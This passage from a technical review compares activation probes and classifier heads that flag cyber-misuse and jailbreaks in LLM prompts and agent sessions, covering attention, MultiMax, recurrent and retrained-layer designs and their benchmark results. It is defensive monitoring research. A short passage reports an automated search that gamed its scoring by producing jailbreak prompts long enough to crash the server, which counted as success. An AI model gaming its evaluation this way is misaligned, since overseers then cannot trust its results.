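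Above 10,000 chunks, each point on the curve comes from a single training run, so small bumps may be due to the random seed. The comparison also has no linear probe, so it doesn't show how many labels an MLP needs to beat one. On small training sets, further passes over the data sometimes made the probes worse on new conversations, so a developer with few examples should save the probe at several points during training and keep the version that does best on validation data.

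The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Alfano and colleagues trained the MLP probe once on about 325,000 chunks from their synthetic attack campaign, and once on about 316,000 chunks that also included deployment data and examples bought from vendors. On test sessions from deployment and vendors, the mixed training set raised the probe's score from 0.647 to 0.774, which corresponds to an increase in average recall from about 33% to 57%. On the synthetic sessions, its score fell by only 0.009.

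## Combining evidence across tokens with attention or memory

An MLP probe scores each token separately, so a rule has to combine the scores into one decision. On Gemini, averaging a linear probe's scores missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, while taking the highest moving average flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. Newer designs learn how to combine tokens. Some learn which tokens should count, and others keep a memory that they update at every token.

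### Attention probes

An attention probe averages over tokens but learns how much each one counts. It first passes every activation through a small network, which gives a shorter vector yₜ for token t. Two trained vectors then read yₜ. The query q sets the token's weight in the average, and the value vector v sets its contribution to the score:

z = Σₜ exp(q · yₜ) (v · yₜ) / Σₜ exp(q · yₜ)

Each head consists of one q and one v, and a probe with several heads adds up their scores. If q is all zeros, every token counts equally and the result is an ordinary mean.

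In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text, 10 harmful tokens score +4 and 990 harmless ones score −2, so the mean is −1.94. If q · yₜ is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one, and the text's score rises to +1.60.

In a language model's own attention, every token computes a new query and compares it with all earlier tokens. The probe uses the same query throughout, so a token's weight and value never change once the probe has computed them. It only needs two running totals for each head:

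Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + exp(q · yₜ) (v · yₜ)

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ + exp(q · yₜ)

The current score is Nₜ / Dₜ. Each token takes the same amount of work no matter how many came before it, and the probe can discard each activation after processing it. Software usually also tracks the largest q · yₜ so far and rescales both totals to keep the exponentials from overflowing. In the single-head version that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI, this step adds 256 operations per token to the roughly 655,000 that the small network uses.

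A weighted average can still dilute a short attack. If the example text grows to 900,000 tokens with the same 10 harmful ones, the score falls to −1.99. To bring it back to +1.60, q · yₜ for the harmful tokens would have to rise from 5 to about 11.8. Short training texts don't require such a large difference, so a probe trained on them may not learn it.

### Taking a maximum over tokens or windows

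Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MultiMax to avoid this dilution. Each head takes its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

z = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Different heads can pick different tokens. Harmless padding can't lower the score but can raise it, because each extra token could produce a higher value in any head.

Their rolling attention probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each run of 10 tokens and takes the highest one. For a single head,

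z̄ₜ = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ), for j = t − 9 to t

z = maxₜ z̄ₜ

McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of window with a plain average. Learned weights can give more influence to the most informative words in a window, but they also make the score more sensitive to stray tokens. Suppose one token has a value of +10 and its nine neighbors each have −2. With equal weights, the window scores −0.8. If the stray token has 20 times the weight of each neighbor, the window scores about +6.3.

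Both designs need few resources during streaming. MultiMax stores one number per head, and the rolling probe stores the weights and values of the last 10 tokens plus the highest average so far. But neither score can go down, so a text that crosses the threshold stays flagged however harmless the rest is. This is no problem for a system that makes one decision about a whole prompt, as Google DeepMind's does, but it makes these designs less suitable for following a conversation.

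### Results on Gemini

The table compares these designs with prompted language models. The published weighted errors don't match the weights stated in the paper, so the third column gives the errors recalculated with those weights.

| Classifier | Published weighted error | With stated weights | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
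| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 2.50% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 2.64% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
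| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 10.6% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 12.3% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% |

The attention probe missed far fewer jailbreaks than the linear mean probe, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks. It raised no false alarms on long prompts, so its problem is dilution. The table therefore contradicts the paper's stated reason for replacing attention with MultiMax, which is that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

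MultiMax caught nearly every long attack but flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts. With 20 heads, it flagged 82% of them. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe with ordinary attention and switched it to MultiMax only after training. That version flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts and 70% of the harmless security conversations. One likely reason is that a token with a tiny attention weight hardly affects the training loss, so training does little to control its value. MultiMax doesn't use the attention weights, so it can select these tokens.

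No classifier was best on every test set. The rolling attention probe had low error rates on both kinds of long prompt, although it was trained only on short texts. It did less well elsewhere, missing 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 28% for the AlphaEvolve design and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The differences among the leading probes are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues resampled their 100 training runs per design to estimate how often one design would beat another if a developer kept the best run. The selected rolling probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. This method accounts for variation between random starting points, but not for the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Kramár and colleagues say the wide error bars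 in their plots make it hard to recommend a single design.

The rolling probe scored with MultiMax has a published error of 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.21% for Pro, although it is also described in the paper's text as outperforming all the language models. With the stated weights, its error is lower than Pro's but still higher than Flash's. The table fits better with the more modest claim in the paper's introduction that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro, and better than Flash-Lite.

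Training on long prompts fixed most of the ordinary attention probe's problem. The share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to 1.3%, and its weighted error fell to 2.38%, the lowest of any probe. So the design can handle long inputs if its training data includes some. The 22-fold increase in training cost is manageable for developers who need one probe, since the training set is small and they train it only once, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to try thousands of designs.

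### Searching for designs with AlphaEvolve

Kramár and colleagues searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The system tests each new version automatically and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe.

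The researchers kept two of the designs from the search. The earlier one is a MultiMax probe with a linear layer that combines the heads, and its weighted error was 2.87%. The later one adds complicated gates and extra terms that regulate training, and its weighted error was 2.53%. The search led to the same basic idea the researchers had, that the probe should pick out extreme tokens instead of averaging.

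The search may have had an advantage on long prompts. The score it optimized excluded jailbreaks and harmless long prompts but apparently included long attacks. If so, the search favored designs that handle long attacks, even though each probe was trained on short texts.

Some of the search's apparent progress was noise. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement came from lucky starting points, and the final designs gained less on the test sets than the search scores had suggested. They reduced the noise by training each candidate from several seeds. Late in the search, the programs filled with strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy suggestions.

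An automatic search can also exploit flaws in how its results are scored. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring counted the missing answer as a success. The team recommends starting with small runs and tracking extra measures that the search doesn't optimize. The probe found by automatic search was no better than the hand-designed rolling probe, so most developers can reasonably start with the rolling probe.

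### Forgetting old evidence

A probe that monitors a conversation needs a score that can fall as well as rise. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, the probe should flag the request but not the refusal that follows. The running average in an attention probe can fall, but may fall very slowly.

Suppose a conversation opens with a harmful request of 100 tokens, each with a value of +4 and about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. If ordinary harmless tokens with a value of −2 follow, it takes about 4,000 of them to bring the score down to zero. An attack later in a conversation is harder to detect, because its tokens have to outweigh everything before them.

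A simple remedy is to shrink both running totals a little at every token:

Nₜ = γ Nₜ₋₁ + exp(q · yₜ) (v · yₜ)

Dₜ = γ Dₜ₋₁ + exp(q · yₜ)

With a decay factor γ of 0.99, the score in the example returns to zero after about 330 harmless tokens instead of 4,000. The probe still stores only two numbers per head.

OpenAI uses a design of this kind, which Makelov, Xu and colleagues present in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (November 2026). According to Alfano and colleagues, it passes each token through an MLP, combines the results with fixed-query attention and decay, and is trained on one label per turn of the conversation. OpenAI's form of decay may differ from the simple one above. Turn labels are finer-grained than session labels, but a long turn by an agent can still mix harmful and harmless steps.

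A constant decay factor discounts tokens by age alone, regardless of their content. At γ = 0.99, a token from 500 steps earlier keeps only 0.7% of its weight, even if it names the company under attack. This could make it harder to detect requests that users spread over many messages, though the language model's activations also carry information forward from earlier tokens.

### A memory that learns what to keep

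A recurrent network can learn when to forget. ICP, Reflection AI's probe, uses a version called minGRU, which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024). It keeps a list of numbers m as its memory and updates each one at every token. In its simplest form, the update is

gₜ = σ(G yₜ + c)

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ (M yₜ + d)

z = w · mₜ + b

G and M are trained matrices, and c and d are lists of constants. The gate gₜ has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. The closer that value is to 1, the more the number is replaced with new information from the current token.

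For example, suppose a harmful request sets one of these numbers to 1. If the gate is 0.001 at each of the next 500 tokens and those tokens contribute nothing, the number falls only to 0.61. If a refusal then opens with a token whose gate is 0.9, the number drops to 0.06. Fixed-query attention can't clear old evidence in response to a new token.

The gate depends only on the current token, not on the memory, so the software can process all the tokens of a session in parallel during training. This matters for sessions of up to 221,000 tokens.

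ICP passes 64 features per token into a memory of 128 numbers. Its published weight count is consistent with the update above. The memory accounts for less than 5% of the probe's arithmetic, and the probe has to store only those 128 numbers per conversation, however long it gets.

### Results on Beam

Alfano and colleagues trained six probe designs on the same labeled chunks of agent sessions and compared them with three language models prompted as classifiers. The table gives partial AUROC on chunks and on sessions, and recall on chunks at the stricter 1% threshold.

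| Classifier | Score on chunks | Score on whole sessions | Harmful chunks caught, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (ICP) | 0.884 | 0.950 | 65.0% |
| Recurrent (Mamba-2) | 0.878 | 0.947 | 67.5% |
| Attention to recent tokens plus minGRU | 0.875 | 0.949 | 69.3% |
| Attention to all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 | 57.3% |
| MLP, no memory | 0.835 | 0.939 | 50.3% |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 0.930 | 43.4% |
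| Kimi K3 | 0.781 | 0.910 | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.769 | 0.886 | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.756 | 0.910 | 36.8% |

The four leading probes score within 0.013 of each other on chunks, with standard errors of about 0.006 each, so their exact order is unreliable. Mamba-2 and the mixed design caught more harmful chunks than ICP at the stricter threshold, but they also flagged more harmless ones. Whether a probe has a flexible memory seems to matter more than which kind it has.

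Computation and memory use are a better basis for choosing among them. In the design that attends to all earlier tokens, each token computes its own query, as in a language model, so the work per token grows with the length of the session. For a session of 41,000 tokens, which is about the average, this design needs roughly 890 billion operations, compared with 28 billion for ICP. It also has to store 512 numbers for every earlier token, and it detected harm no better than the recurrent probes.

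The gap between ICP and the MLP probe is large enough to matter, especially at the stricter threshold. Memory probably helps because a step in an attack can look ordinary on its own. In one deployment session with eight harmful and eight harmless chunks, ICP flagged exactly the eight harmful ones, while the MLP probe missed four of the model's later harmful actions. Alfano and colleagues chose this session to illustrate the difference, so it isn't typical. The MLP probe still did fairly well overall, presumably because each of the language model's activations already contains much of the relevant history.

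More surprisingly, fixed-query attention did worse than the MLP probe, which has no memory. Slow forgetting is a plausible explanation. At the looser 5% threshold, fixed-query attention flagged 16.7% of harmless chunks, compared with 8.7% for the MLP probe. The result doesn't count against the Google DeepMind or OpenAI designs, because this version had a single head and neither windows nor decay. Alfano and colleagues describe their baselines as related designs, not copies of the other companies' systems.

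These tests don't show whether a recurrent probe is better than a rolling one, because Reflection AI didn't test a rolling probe and Google DeepMind's main comparison doesn't include a recurrent one. ICP also didn't have to generalize from short texts to long ones, the problem that led to the rolling design, because half of its training sessions had more than 18,600 tokens.

Probes and language models both got worse at detection later in long sessions, though ICP stayed ahead on chunks. Only 29 of the synthetic test sessions ran past 128,000 tokens, and the decline may be due to harder cases in the later parts of sessions. It is unknown how well a recurrent probe would find a short attack among 900,000 tokens of code.

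### Scoring chunks or whole sessions

The probe's design seems to matter less when performance is measured on sessions than on chunks. ICP leads the MLP probe, which leads fixed-query attention, on both chunks and sessions. But ICP's lead over fixed-query attention shrinks from 0.098 on chunks to 0.020 on sessions, or from about 19 percentage points to 4 in average recall at false positive rates up to 10%.

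Harmful sessions in the test set have about nine harmful chunks on average, and a session counts as caught if the probe flags any chunk in it. A probe can therefore miss most of the harmful chunks and still get full credit. It also gets credit for mistakenly flagging a harmless chunk if another chunk in the session is harmful.

The timing of ICP's first flag in the 2,828 harmful sessions shows how much this hides. At the looser threshold, the first flag came

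- in the first harmful chunk in 1,586 sessions (56%)
- after that chunk in 795 sessions (28%)
- before it in 279 sessions (10%)
- never in 168 sessions (6%)

The session measure counts the first three groups as equally good, which gives a recall of 94%. This is reasonable for a team that reviews suspicious sessions afterwards, but a flag after the first harmful chunk may be too late for a system that has to stop an agent before it runs a command. Some of the early flags may be useful warnings, since the labels don't mark the exact token where harm becomes apparent.

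Training labels can reverse the ranking of probes. At all three learning rates that Alfano and colleagues tried, probes trained on chunk labels were better at finding harmful chunks, while those trained on session labels were better at finding harmful sessions. Chunk labels raised the score on requests by 0.24 to 0.29, but session labels raised the score on sessions by only 0.011 to 0.017.

This is consistent with how each type of label trains the probe. With a session label, the probe can do well by finding any sign that a session is harmful, such as a suspicious instruction at the start, and keeping its score high from then on, because the loss doesn't penalize high scores on the harmless parts of a harmful session. Training with chunk labels penalizes those scores, so the probe has to learn to lower its score when the model refuses or returns to ordinary work, but it trains the probe less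 directly to classify whole sessions.

Google DeepMind trained its Gemini probes with one label for each prompt or conversation, which suits a system that produces one decision for the whole input.

### Where language-model classifiers did better

On agent sessions, every probe had a higher chunk score than the three language models. Most of the difference came from harmful actions by the guarded model, not harmful requests. At the looser threshold, Kimi K3 caught 85% of harmful requests but only 68% of harmful assistance, while ICP caught 95% and 92%.

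ICP's training probably accounts for part of this lead. The same procedure labeled both the training and test data, so ICP could learn that procedure's patterns, including its mistakes. The competing classifiers had to apply the same policy from a single prompt. Alfano and colleagues did give them one advantage by showing them exactly where each chunk began and ended.

ICP no longer led on tests that took their harmful and harmless examples from other sources. On the 1,750 single cybersecurity requests mentioned earlier, from the benchmark CyberSecEval, the language models scored between 0.877 and 0.893, compared with 0.867 for ICP. Fixed-query attention scored 0.873, but its difference from ICP is within the margin of error. ICP's usual advantage over simpler probes may have disappeared because a single short request gives its memory little information to use.

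The language models were also much less likely to flag legitimate security questions. At the stricter threshold, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of the harmful requests and flagged 2 of the 750 harmless ones. ICP caught 67.6% but flagged 15.

The language models also raised fewer false alarms on harmless coding sessions. At the looser threshold, ICP flagged 0.56% of the 3,217 sessions, the MLP probe 0.65% and fixed-query attention 1.62%. None of the language models flagged more than 0.09%. The comparison somewhat favors the language models because they scored most sessions once, as a whole, while the probes scored every token and so had far more chances to raise a false alarm.

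Raising ICP's threshold removes most of these false alarms but also makes recall much lower. At the higher threshold, ICP flagged only 3 of the coding sessions, and the language models flagged none.

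## Retraining the model's last layers as a classifier head

All the probes described so far are trained from scratch on the guarded model's activations. A classifier head can instead start from the model's own layers, which are already trained to process those activations. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the last layer or layers of a language model and retrained the copy to recognize harmful prompts.

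### Branching off near the end of the model

With one retrained layer, the method has four steps:

1. The guarded model processes the user's prompt as usual, and the system keeps the activations that enter the last layer.
2. The system appends a question about the prompt and runs it through the same unchanged lower layers, where the question's tokens can draw on the whole prompt.
3. The retrained copy of the last layer processes all these activations in place of the original layer.
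4. The model's usual output step turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next word, and the system reads off the probability of "harmful".

The appended question contains a warning that harmful content may be hidden in fiction or code words, a request for a verdict, and the start of an answer, "The dialog was". During training, the copied layer learns to continue this answer with "harmful" or "not".

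The branch can't change what the production model writes, because the original last layer is still in place and produces the answer. Each token draws only on earlier tokens, so a question placed after the prompt doesn't affect the prompt's activations, and the system discards the question before the model starts to answer. The alternative is to train the production model itself to classify. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided this because it could harm the model's other abilities, make safeguards harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process.

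Asking a model whether an answer is safe, without retraining it, takes less compute but is less accurate. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), using four open models and BeaverTails, a set of safe and unsafe answers. The unmodified models reached an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.86, compared with 0.85 to 0.91 for linear probes on the same models.

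### The one-layer result

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the head and their probes on the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts about biological weapons, using the largest model in a Claude 3 Sonnet family. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, some of which were absent from the training data. The other 2,500 were prompts that human attackers had used to get a harmful answer from a model. The table compares the head with the probes and with separate classifiers from the same model family.

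| Classifier | Cost as a share of the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Appended-question probe | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the separate classifier costing 25% |
| Largest model, fully retrained | 100% | Slightly better than the heads |

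The post describes the one-layer head as slightly better than the 25% classifier in some places and similar to it in others. The scores are averages over only three training runs, so "about equal" is the safer reading. Matching the classifier with about a sixth of the compute is still a strong result.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement, as any differences were within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the lower layers, prompted by the question, have already gathered most of the evidence. Early experiments also showed that linear probes worked well right up to the final layer, so branching off late loses little information.

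Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on the number of retrained layers, though less so with small batches. They made the rate inversely proportional to that number, so a head that retrained a tenth of the model used ten times the usual rate.

### How far to trust the cost figures

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the 4.25% is an illustration. It appears to combine 3% for the appended question with 1.25% for one layer of an 80-layer model. But the post also describes heads that retrained up to half of the model's layers, and the largest retrained 16. If that means the model has 32 layers, one layer would use about 3% of the model's compute and the whole head, including the appended question, about 6%. That is still only a quarter of the compute used by the classifier it matches.

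Prompt length affects the relative increase in compute more than the number of layers does. The published question is roughly 140 tokens long, and the large model must process all of them. This adds about 0.7% to a prompt of 19,000 tokens, but 70% to a prompt of 200 tokens. The separate classifier also reads the question, but uses a quarter of the compute per token. In an 80-layer model, the head therefore uses less compute than the 25% classifier only for prompts longer than about 450 tokens. As with the appended-question probe, the extra tokens can also delay the start of the answer.

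The layer itself may require less computation than the illustration suggests. To classify at the last token, a single retrained layer needs only the key and value vectors of each earlier token, which attention uses to pass information forward. Computing these takes about a sixth of a standard layer's arithmetic. With two or more retrained layers, all but the last must run in full on every token.

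### Higher validation loss with equal test performance

The heads did surprisingly badly on data like their training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured each classifier's loss on the last 100 batches of training, about 3,200 synthetic prompts that it had not yet seen. The heads' losses were much higher than those of fully trained classifiers with the same test performance, and close to those of small classifiers that did far worse on the test.

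They attribute this to the head inheriting the larger model's ability to generalize. The synthetic validation prompts resemble the training prompts, so scoring well on them doesn't require this ability, but the test prompts include unfamiliar disguises and real attacks. A fully trained classifier can also adjust all its layers to fit quirks of the synthetic text, which lowers its loss without helping it catch real attackers.

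The choice of measures could also explain part of the puzzle. Loss depends on the exact probabilities, while log-space AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks prompts. A classifier that gives every harmful prompt 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 ranks them perfectly but has a loss of 0.51. One that gives 0.99 and 0.01 instead, but swaps the two scores for 2% of prompts, ranks them less well but has a loss of only 0.10. The comparison changes both the measure and the data, so it can't separate the two explanations. Computing log-space AUROC on the synthetic validation prompts would separate them.

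A developer who picks a classifier by its loss on synthetic prompts could reject the better one. Testing classifiers on held-out attacks and real harmless traffic is a better way to choose.

### Retraining only the tokens after the prompt

A classifier can also reuse the model's computation if fine-tuning adjusts many layers, but only for the appended question. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds small trained matrices to a model's weights. Ordinary LoRA changes how the model processes every token, so a LoRA classifier has to run the whole prompt again. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) turn on the added matrices only when the appended question begins. They prove that all internal states before that point are identical to the original model's, so the classifier can reuse the model's stored keys and values.

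IBM researchers trained a jailbreak detector of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter Granite model and tested it on 3,282 prompts from unfamiliar datasets. It caught 86.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 1.3% of the harmless prompts. An ordinary LoRA detector caught 89.8% and flagged 1.1%. In separate timing tests on seven models, the evaluation step ran 2 to 7 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA on 250-token prompts. For most models, it ran more than 20 times as fast on the longest prompts.

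*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version for the serving engine vLLM in which the reuse works in both directions. If the classifier checks a prompt first, the model can use the stored results when it writes its answer.

This design suits short instructions. Greenewald and colleagues start one of their other classifiers with only four tokens, which would remove most of the computation the question adds. A one-layer head may need the longer question, because the layers below it have not been trained for the task and the right evidence reaches the head only if the question's wording draws it out.

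### Heads that score every token

Other heads score each token directly from the serving model's activations. They need no appended question, so they are better suited to streaming. They are larger than the probes in earlier sections but work in much the same way.

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a multi-layer neural network to the last layer, alongside the step that predicts the next token. They trained this head on the same dataset as WildGuard, an external classifier, so the two can be compared fairly directly. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the head's average F1 was 79.3 on prompts and 84.3 on answers. A version of WildGuard fine-tuned from the same Gemma model scored 77.1 and 82.9. On answers, the head led on only one of the two test datasets and was 2 points behind on the other.

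Those scores come from judging each text once, at its final token. A streaming system acts on the first flag, which is much harder. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt ShieldHead and tested it on Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard prompts. Its F1 was 58.5 when only the last token counted and 33.1 when a flag on any token counted. They had no released training code, so the original might do better.

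Their own head, Kelp, keeps a recurrent memory and trains with a loss designed for harm that appears late in an answer. The loss labels the first ten tokens of every answer harmless and gives the last ten the answer's own label. In between, it penalizes abrupt changes or drops in the score. Kelp's F1 on the same answers was 84.6 at the last token and 83.3 under the streaming rule. A simple head without either feature scored 49.8 under the streaming rule. Adding only the memory raised this to 50.9 and adding only the loss lowered it to 41.2, so the gain on this dataset depended on using both.

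Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, let the head work out for itself where harm begins. After each pass through the training data, they look at how the head's score rose during each harmful answer. The next target for token t is

qₜ = β + (1 − β) cₜ

where cₜ is the share of the total rise that had happened by token t. The developer lowers β from 1 to 0 over the passes, so the targets gradually move from the answer's label to the head's own estimate. If nine tenths of the rise comes after token 200, the tokens before it end up with targets of at most 0.1.

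The refined targets mattered more than which layers the head read. When every token was labeled with the whole answer's label, the head raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful answers in one test. With the refined targets, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31, and its streaming F1 rose from 87.7 to 93.6. Since the misses tripled, some of this change may be equivalent to setting a stricter threshold. Letting the head choose its layers for each token added almost nothing on its own.

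ADTGuard had a higher streaming F1 than separate guard models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on four of five datasets, but by less than a point on three of those. Its reported lead over Kelp on answers to WildGuard prompts is much larger, at 25.75 points. Kelp scored 60.1 in that comparison, but Li and colleagues report 83.3, which would reduce the lead to about 2.5 points. The two Kelp scores may differ because Wei and colleagues used the base version of Qwen3-8B rather than the instruction-tuned one.

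A per-token head can run on a separate model instead of the serving model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) puts a linear head on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which takes a short safety policy, the prompt and the answer as input. It replaces an earlier version that generated a label for each verdict. Scoring a token takes about 1.6 billion operations, far more than a head that reuses the serving model's activations needs, but the developer can keep the same guard when the serving model changes.

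### Size and latency

The heads that reuse the serving model add little arithmetic compared with a separate guard, but their running times vary widely.

| Head | Trained weights | Activations read | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | About 91 million on an 8-billion-parameter model | Last layer | 0.4 ms per token (0.8%) |
| Kelp | 20 million | Intermediate activations, with memory | 0.42 ms per token (1.9%) |
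| ADTGuard | 15.6 million | Four layers chosen per token, with memory | 2.33 ms per token (12.4%) |
| Attention head of Meyoyan and Del Corro | 35 million | All layers | 13.8 ms per prompt (52%) |

ADTGuard has the fewest weights but takes more than five times as long per token as ShieldHead or Kelp. A likely reason is that it runs many small operations one after another, and at this scale starting each operation takes longer than doing its arithmetic. A developer should measure a head's latency instead of estimating it from its size.

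The 35-million-parameter head reads every layer of Llama 3.2 3B and raised the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds. Running a separate guard with 7 or 8 billion parameters before the model took 100 to 123 milliseconds in total, and peak memory was 21 to 23 gigabytes, compared with 7 with the head. Running the guard in parallel with the model would narrow the time difference somewhat. Meyoyan and Del Corro, like Wei and colleagues, timed one request at a time, so their figures may not hold on a busy server that batches many conversations.

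These heads also use more compute than the probes in earlier sections. ShieldHead needs about 180 million operations per token and Kelp about 40 million, compared with 688,000 for Reflection AI's recurrent probe.

### When a head is worth its cost

A retrained layer is easiest to justify if the system already appends a question for a probe. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, the question adds 3% to compute and the layer adds only another 1.25 percentage points. The layer raises performance from somewhere between that of the 2% and 9% classifiers to about that of the 25% classifier. If the system doesn't append a question, moving from a moving-average probe to a head multiplies the added compute by about 40, though the probe uses very little to begin with. The move can still be worthwhile when the alternative is a large external classifier. The one-layer head also worked well as the first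 stage of a cascade.

A more complex head helps most when the answer can't be read fairly directly from the activations. Krishna and colleagues compared linear probes with a narrow copy of the language model that runs alongside it and reads every layer. Both add less than 1% to the model's compute. Averaged over four models, the narrow copy's AUROC was about 0.04 higher than the linear probes' on unsafe prompts and answers, but 0.15 higher on detecting summaries that contradict their source. Spotting a contradiction requires comparing two texts, which is harder to do with a weighted sum of activations. Detecting disguised misuse may sometimes require similar reasoning, but detecting ordinary harmful requests mostly doesn't.

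Larger heads may also cope better with unfamiliar text. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested on ToxicChat after training on either ToxicChat or WildGuardMix. With WildGuardMix, F1 was 12 points lower for their attention head, 16 points lower for their small learned-score probe and 20 points lower for fixed pooling.

The case for a head over a probe is weaker than it was in 2025, because probe training has improved. The all-layer probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained in 2026 almost matched an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and their production safeguard has no retrained layer. They don't report comparing this probe with a one-layer head, so it is unclear how much of the head's advantage remains. A developer should try the better-trained probe first and add a retrained layer only if the layer catches clearly more held-out attacks than the probe at the same false positive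 rate.

Like the probes in the same study, Anthropic's head has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it. The 2,500 human-written attacks in the test targeted Claude 3.5 models behind other classifiers, and the attackers had no access to the head. Adaptive attackers may be able to exploit the appended question by writing prompt text that influences the answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call for testing these classifiers with attacks aimed directly at them before anyone relies on them.

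## Averaging a probe's score with another classifier's

A developer who runs a probe alongside a second classifier can merge their scores. The simplest way is a weighted average of the logits:

z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

Suppose the probe gives a text a logit of 3 and an external classifier gives it −1. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the combined logit is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−1) = 1.2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.77. The combined score needs its own threshold because averaging changes the spread of scores for harmless texts.

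Averaging probabilities instead of logits gives different results. *HEDGE* (2026), which describes a combination of five detectors of AI-generated images, uses logits because converting them to probabilities can make large differences very small. Suppose the two classifiers give one text logits of 8 and −1 and another text 3 and −1. The average probabilities are 0.63 and 0.61, while the average logits are 3.5 and 1.0. These differences matter for a misuse classifier that flags only one harmless text in a thousand, because it has to distinguish between texts with very high scores. However, logits have no upper or lower limit, so one very confident classifier can override the other.

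### Putting the scores on one scale

The weights in an average are a poor guide to each classifier's influence if the two classifiers use different scales. If a probe's logits on harmless texts have a standard deviation of 5 and an external classifier's have a standard deviation of 1, an equal-weight average depends mostly on the probe's score.

Such differences arise easily, even between probes. A stronger weight penalty shrinks a probe's logits, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a penalty 100 times as strong for their mean and moving-average probes as for their appended-question probe. The gap is wider when the second classifier is a prompted language model. Alfano and colleagues compared probe logits with whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and a developer can't sensibly average the two directly. Dividing the scores by 100 and converting them to logits helps, but scores of 0 and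 100 would become infinite, so the developer has to cap them first.

One remedy is to rescale each classifier's scores using the same harmless validation texts, so that its median score becomes 0 and its threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate becomes 1. This makes the scores comparable near the threshold, where they affect decisions. Dividing by the standard deviation is simpler, but the standard deviation mostly reflects ordinary texts that neither classifier would flag.

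The spread of each classifier's logits determines how much it influences the average. The mean of the logits doesn't matter, because adding a constant to one classifier's logits raises every text's combined score by the same amount, and changing the threshold cancels out the increase.

Whole-number scores also produce many ties. When Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 1% of 3,846 harmless validation sessions, their probe flagged 38, the most allowed. The language model Kimi K3 flagged only 23, because lowering its threshold to the next score would have exceeded the limit. Adding even a lightly weighted probe score would break most ties and let a developer set the threshold right at the limit.

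### Why the classifiers need to make different mistakes

As with probes on different layers, averaging helps to the extent that the errors differ. For two classifiers with the same error variance σ² and an error correlation of r, the earlier formula for the variance of an average reduces to

σ² (1 + r) / 2

At a correlation of 0.9, 95% of the variance remains. At 0.5, 75% remains.

At very low false positive rates, a modest drop in variance can prevent many misses. Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful texts score 4, with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each row of the table uses the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless texts.

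| Classifier | Error variance | Harmful texts missed |
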